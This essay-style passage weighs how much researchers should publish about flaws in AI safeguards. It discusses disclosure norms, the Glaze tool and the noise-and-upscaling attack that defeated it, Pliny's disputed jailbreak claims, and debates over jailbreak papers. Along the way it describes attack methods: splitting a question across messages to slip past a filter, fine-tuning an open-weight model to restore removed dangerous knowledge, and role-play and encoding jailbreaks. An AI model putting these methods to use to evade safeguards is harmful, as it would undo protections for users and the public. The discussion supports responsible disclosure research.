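This comparison usually favours publishing software flaws, because a vendor can often write a complete repair within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. The case for publishing flaws in locks is weaker, because they are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Much misuse of AI is even harder to prevent, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief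 executive on the telephone, and nobody can easily stop people from recognising one another by voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a researcher could accept this conclusion and still publish.

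Their conclusion also applies unevenly to flaws in safeguards. They mostly considered research that creates a new ability, such as writing convincing fake news. A flaw in a chatbot's filter is more like a software bug, because the company runs the filter on its own computers and can change it for every user at once. A flaw in an open-weight model is closer to the master key, because the developer can't change the copies other people hold.

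### Two flaws compared

Five questions from this debate can help a researcher decide how much to publish. Suppose one tester has found that the chemistry company's filter misses questions split over several messages. Another has found a cheap way to restore an open-weight model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, after its developer announced that unlearning had removed that knowledge.

| Question | The chemistry filter | The open-weight model |
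|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fix it? | Yes, by letting the filter read whole conversations | Not in copies that people have already downloaded |
| How soon? | Within weeks | Only in a future model |
| Who else can find it? | Many people, since splitting a question is an obvious trick | Anyone who fine-tunes the model, if harmless text is enough; far fewer people if the attack needs unusual data or settings |
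| How much harm would it enable? | Some, though much of the chemistry is in textbooks | Possibly a great deal, and the developer cannot see who is using the model |
| Who can act on the news? | The company, and others with similar filters | Developers about to release models with the same safeguard, websites that host the model, and governments |

The tester should report the filter's flaw privately, agree on an embargo of about a month, and then publish the method. The embargo gives the company time to fix the flaw, and publication lets other companies check their own filters.

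With the open-weight model, the tester has no reason to wait for a repair. The tester should announce soon that the safeguard fails and how few resources the attack takes, because others may be relying on the developer's claim in deciding to release models protected in the same way. A brief delay would still be worthwhile if it let a developer cancel a release planned for next week. The tester should withhold the training data, the settings and the altered model, unless the attack is so simple that describing the failure reveals how to carry it out.

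How much secrecy protects people depends mostly on who else can find the attack. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each week that a criminal discovers it independently. The chance of discovery during a three-week repair of the filter is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. If people use the open-weight model for three years, or 156 weeks, the chance is about 96 per cent, so secrecy only delays the problem. If the attack is obscure and the weekly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance over three years is about 14 per cent, and secrecy protects people fairly well.

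A developer may deny a flaw that the tester won't demonstrate in public. The tester can then let someone trustworthy repeat the attack in private, much as FAR.AI shares the details missing from its leaderboard with vetted applicants. By contrast, the researchers who broke published tamper-resistant safeguards could release their methods in full at little risk, because they worked with small models and used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

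### The dispute over Glaze

Glaze, from the University of Chicago, is a free tool for artists who fear that someone will fine-tune an image generator on their work and sell imitations. Before an artist posts a picture, Glaze makes small changes to it that people barely notice. The changes shift the generator's internal representation of the picture towards a different style, so a model trained on the picture should learn the wrong style.

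In the original paper, *Glaze* (2023), the developers warned that future attacks might defeat the tool and that a forger could still learn a style from older, unprotected pictures. Artists had downloaded the tool more than 740,000 times by June 2023. Later that year, another team published an attack called IMPRESS. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported several limitations, including the team's reliance on automated scores instead of human judges and the attack's poor results for living artists whose work was not already in the generator's training data.

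Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet these objections. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned an image generator on 18 protected pictures and used it to make images from ten prompts. Five people then compared each image with an imitation from a generator trained on the artist's unprotected work, judging quality and style separately. The success rate is the share of judgments that favour the imitation made from protected pictures. A perfect attack would have a success rate of 50 per cent, because nobody could tell the two imitations apart, while perfect protection would keep the rate near zero.

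In the most effective attack, the forger adds random noise to the protected pictures and then cleans them with an ordinary program for enlarging images. Its median success rate was above 40 per cent against each of the three tools. It worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) as for historical ones (42.2 per cent), so the second objection to IMPRESS did not apply to it.

Glaze had weaknesses even when nobody attacked it. Its developers had reported that imitations of protected art succeeded 6 per cent of the time and imitations of unprotected art failed 4 per cent of the time. In a fair comparison, an imitation of protected art can beat one of unprotected art only if the first succeeds or the second fails, so by those figures it should win at most 10 per cent of the time. Hönig and colleagues measured 30 per cent simply by using a different standard fine-tuning program.

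The judges were paid online workers. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that might show the limits of their tools. Artists might have noticed differences that the workers missed, although the workers may resemble the customers an artist stands to lose. Protection also varied widely between artists, and the tools did not let artists check how vulnerable they were.

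The researchers told the developers of all three tools before publishing. On the Glaze website, its developers thanked them and confirmed that the attack significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. Based on their own reconstruction of the attack, they objected that removing the protection also removed detail from the art, especially in faces and textured pictures. After the researchers shared their code, the developers added a note acknowledging that it produced better images than their reconstruction had. The written description was therefore not quite enough for even a motivated expert team to judge the attack, which is a good reason to give developers the code privately, regardless of how much is published.

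The developers' more basic objection was that an imperfect tool is still worth having, just as people are right to use virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters that sometimes fail. They argued that artists suffer harm every day, and that most understand they will have to update their tools and protect their pictures again. The developers released version 2.1 with changes aimed at this attack.

Hönig and colleagues replied in their paper that the new version adds no protection to pictures already online. An artist can replace a picture with a better-protected copy, but a forger may have saved the old one or find it in an internet archive. The comparison with virus scanners fails here because an updated scanner protects old files too. Forgers can also wait for a new attack and use it on every picture they have collected, and artists cannot defend against an attack that does not exist yet.

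The developers had already conceded much of this. Their information page calls Glaze "not a permanent solution" and says that a future algorithm could leave previously protected art vulnerable. The remaining disagreement is about whether Glaze changes what artists post. If they would post the same pictures with or without it, even weak protection helps them a little, though it slightly alters the art. If Glaze persuades them to post pictures they would have kept back, it may harm them. Neither side has measured this, and doing so would be more useful than developing another attack.

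Publication was justified under the five-question test. Nobody could repair the old pictures, forgers could easily find the method, and the people best placed to act on the findings were thousands of artists whom a private report would never have reached.

The news doesn't seem to have put many artists off. In 2025 another group of researchers presented LightShed, software that detects and removes such protection. According to the University of Texas at San Antonio, it recognised pictures protected by NightShade, a related tool, with 99.98 per cent accuracy. The University of Cambridge reported that people had by then downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. But a download total can only rise, and it doesn't show how many artists still trust the tools or know about the attacks.

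### A jailbreak nobody else can check

Publishing only a claim leaves readers with no evidence to examine. Pliny the Liberator's disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at least came with screenshots. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's internal system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), but VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not confirmed it was genuine.

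In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and withheld it. If the claim is true, withholding the jailbreak was responsible. But readers cannot tell whether a withheld jailbreak works, and the dispute in June is a reason not to take the claim on trust. UK AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 were also secret, but they were much more believable because UK AISI is a government institute and OpenAI confirmed them in its own report, despite having an incentive to play them down.

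An individual can gain some of that credibility by showing the method to an independent expert, as Anthropic did when it asked Katie Moussouris to read Amazon's report. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the write-up, a short code that matches only that text and reveals nothing about it. This lets them prove later that the write-up existed in July, but not that the jailbreak worked.

### What academic careers reward

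Researchers also publish to advance their careers, and some attacks do more for a career than for safety. Javier Rando, one of the researchers who broke Glaze, argued in a post for ICLR Blogposts that jailbreak papers had become a new ImageNet competition, referring to a long-running contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores at labelling pictures. Rando wrote that researchers already know role-play and encodings can defeat refusal training, so another fictional scenario that works 5 per cent more often adds almost nothing. A small variation that gets past a patch also adds almost nothing, in Rando's view, because everyone knows that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

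Rando would accept papers that break a system its developers claim is robust, find a new kind of weakness, or test a new kind of product. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework adds a reason to apply these criteria strictly, since an incremental jailbreak gives attackers another working tool while defenders learn little from it.

Colleagues objected that researchers are bad at predicting which of their papers will matter, and that routine work trains people who may later find something important. Rando included these objections in the post and largely agreed with them, but still wanted researchers to work on more promising problems. FAR.AI's leaderboard supports both sides, because unoriginal jailbreaks gave its testers useful material and are just as available to criminals.

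While Rando wants fewer attack papers, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, want more papers that correct published research. They say that the largest machine-learning conferences have no official way to correct a paper after accepting it. A critic can post a public comment that few people see, write a blog post that no expert reviews, or stay silent. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a poorly tuned rival algorithm, but reported this only on Twitter because a formal paper would have earned no credit. Readers may miss critiques published in less prominent places. One critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2 per cent as many citations as the original.

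The proposed track would put such work through ordinary peer review, involve the criticised researchers, and welcome people who refute their own results. It would probably begin with a pilot. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes, and several of them have written critiques of the kind the track would reward. Their examples still show that important corrections often appear where few researchers will look.

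The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because a paper that breaks a defence its inventors called robust is a refutation, which Rando would welcome. A conference track for refutations would also let researchers earn credit for showing that a claim is false without having to produce a new attack on a live product. It would be too slow for urgent flaws, which researchers need to report privately long before any conference could review a paper.

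### The risk of driving methods into secrecy

Developers may stop describing their methods if they expect outsiders to break every one and publicise the failures. Rando acknowledges that commercial systems are getting more robust in practice, but attributes most of the progress to complex closed systems whose details outsiders cannot see. That secrecy makes it harder to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) adds that attacks on language models increasingly depend on human ingenuity, and that defenders cannot simply use software to find the strongest one. If the attacker and the developer both keep their methods secret, other researchers may be unable to repeat the result.

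There is little evidence that published breaks cause this secrecy. Companies also keep their methods secret because of competitors, and Anthropic has described two generations of its constitutional classifiers in detail, including the attacks that beat them. Secrecy also did not protect Glaze. Its developers had not released the code and told Hönig and colleagues that they could not share it, so the researchers attacked the finished program, as any user could.

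Developers have one good argument for withholding some details. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that both wrote fake news and detected it. When its makers used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect, so anyone with a copy of the detector could have used it to select the most convincing fakes. A safety classifier that criminals could query without limit on their own computers would help them in the same way. This is a reason to restrict copies of the classifier, but a company can do that and still explain publicly how the classifier works and give vetted testers whatever it withholds from the public.
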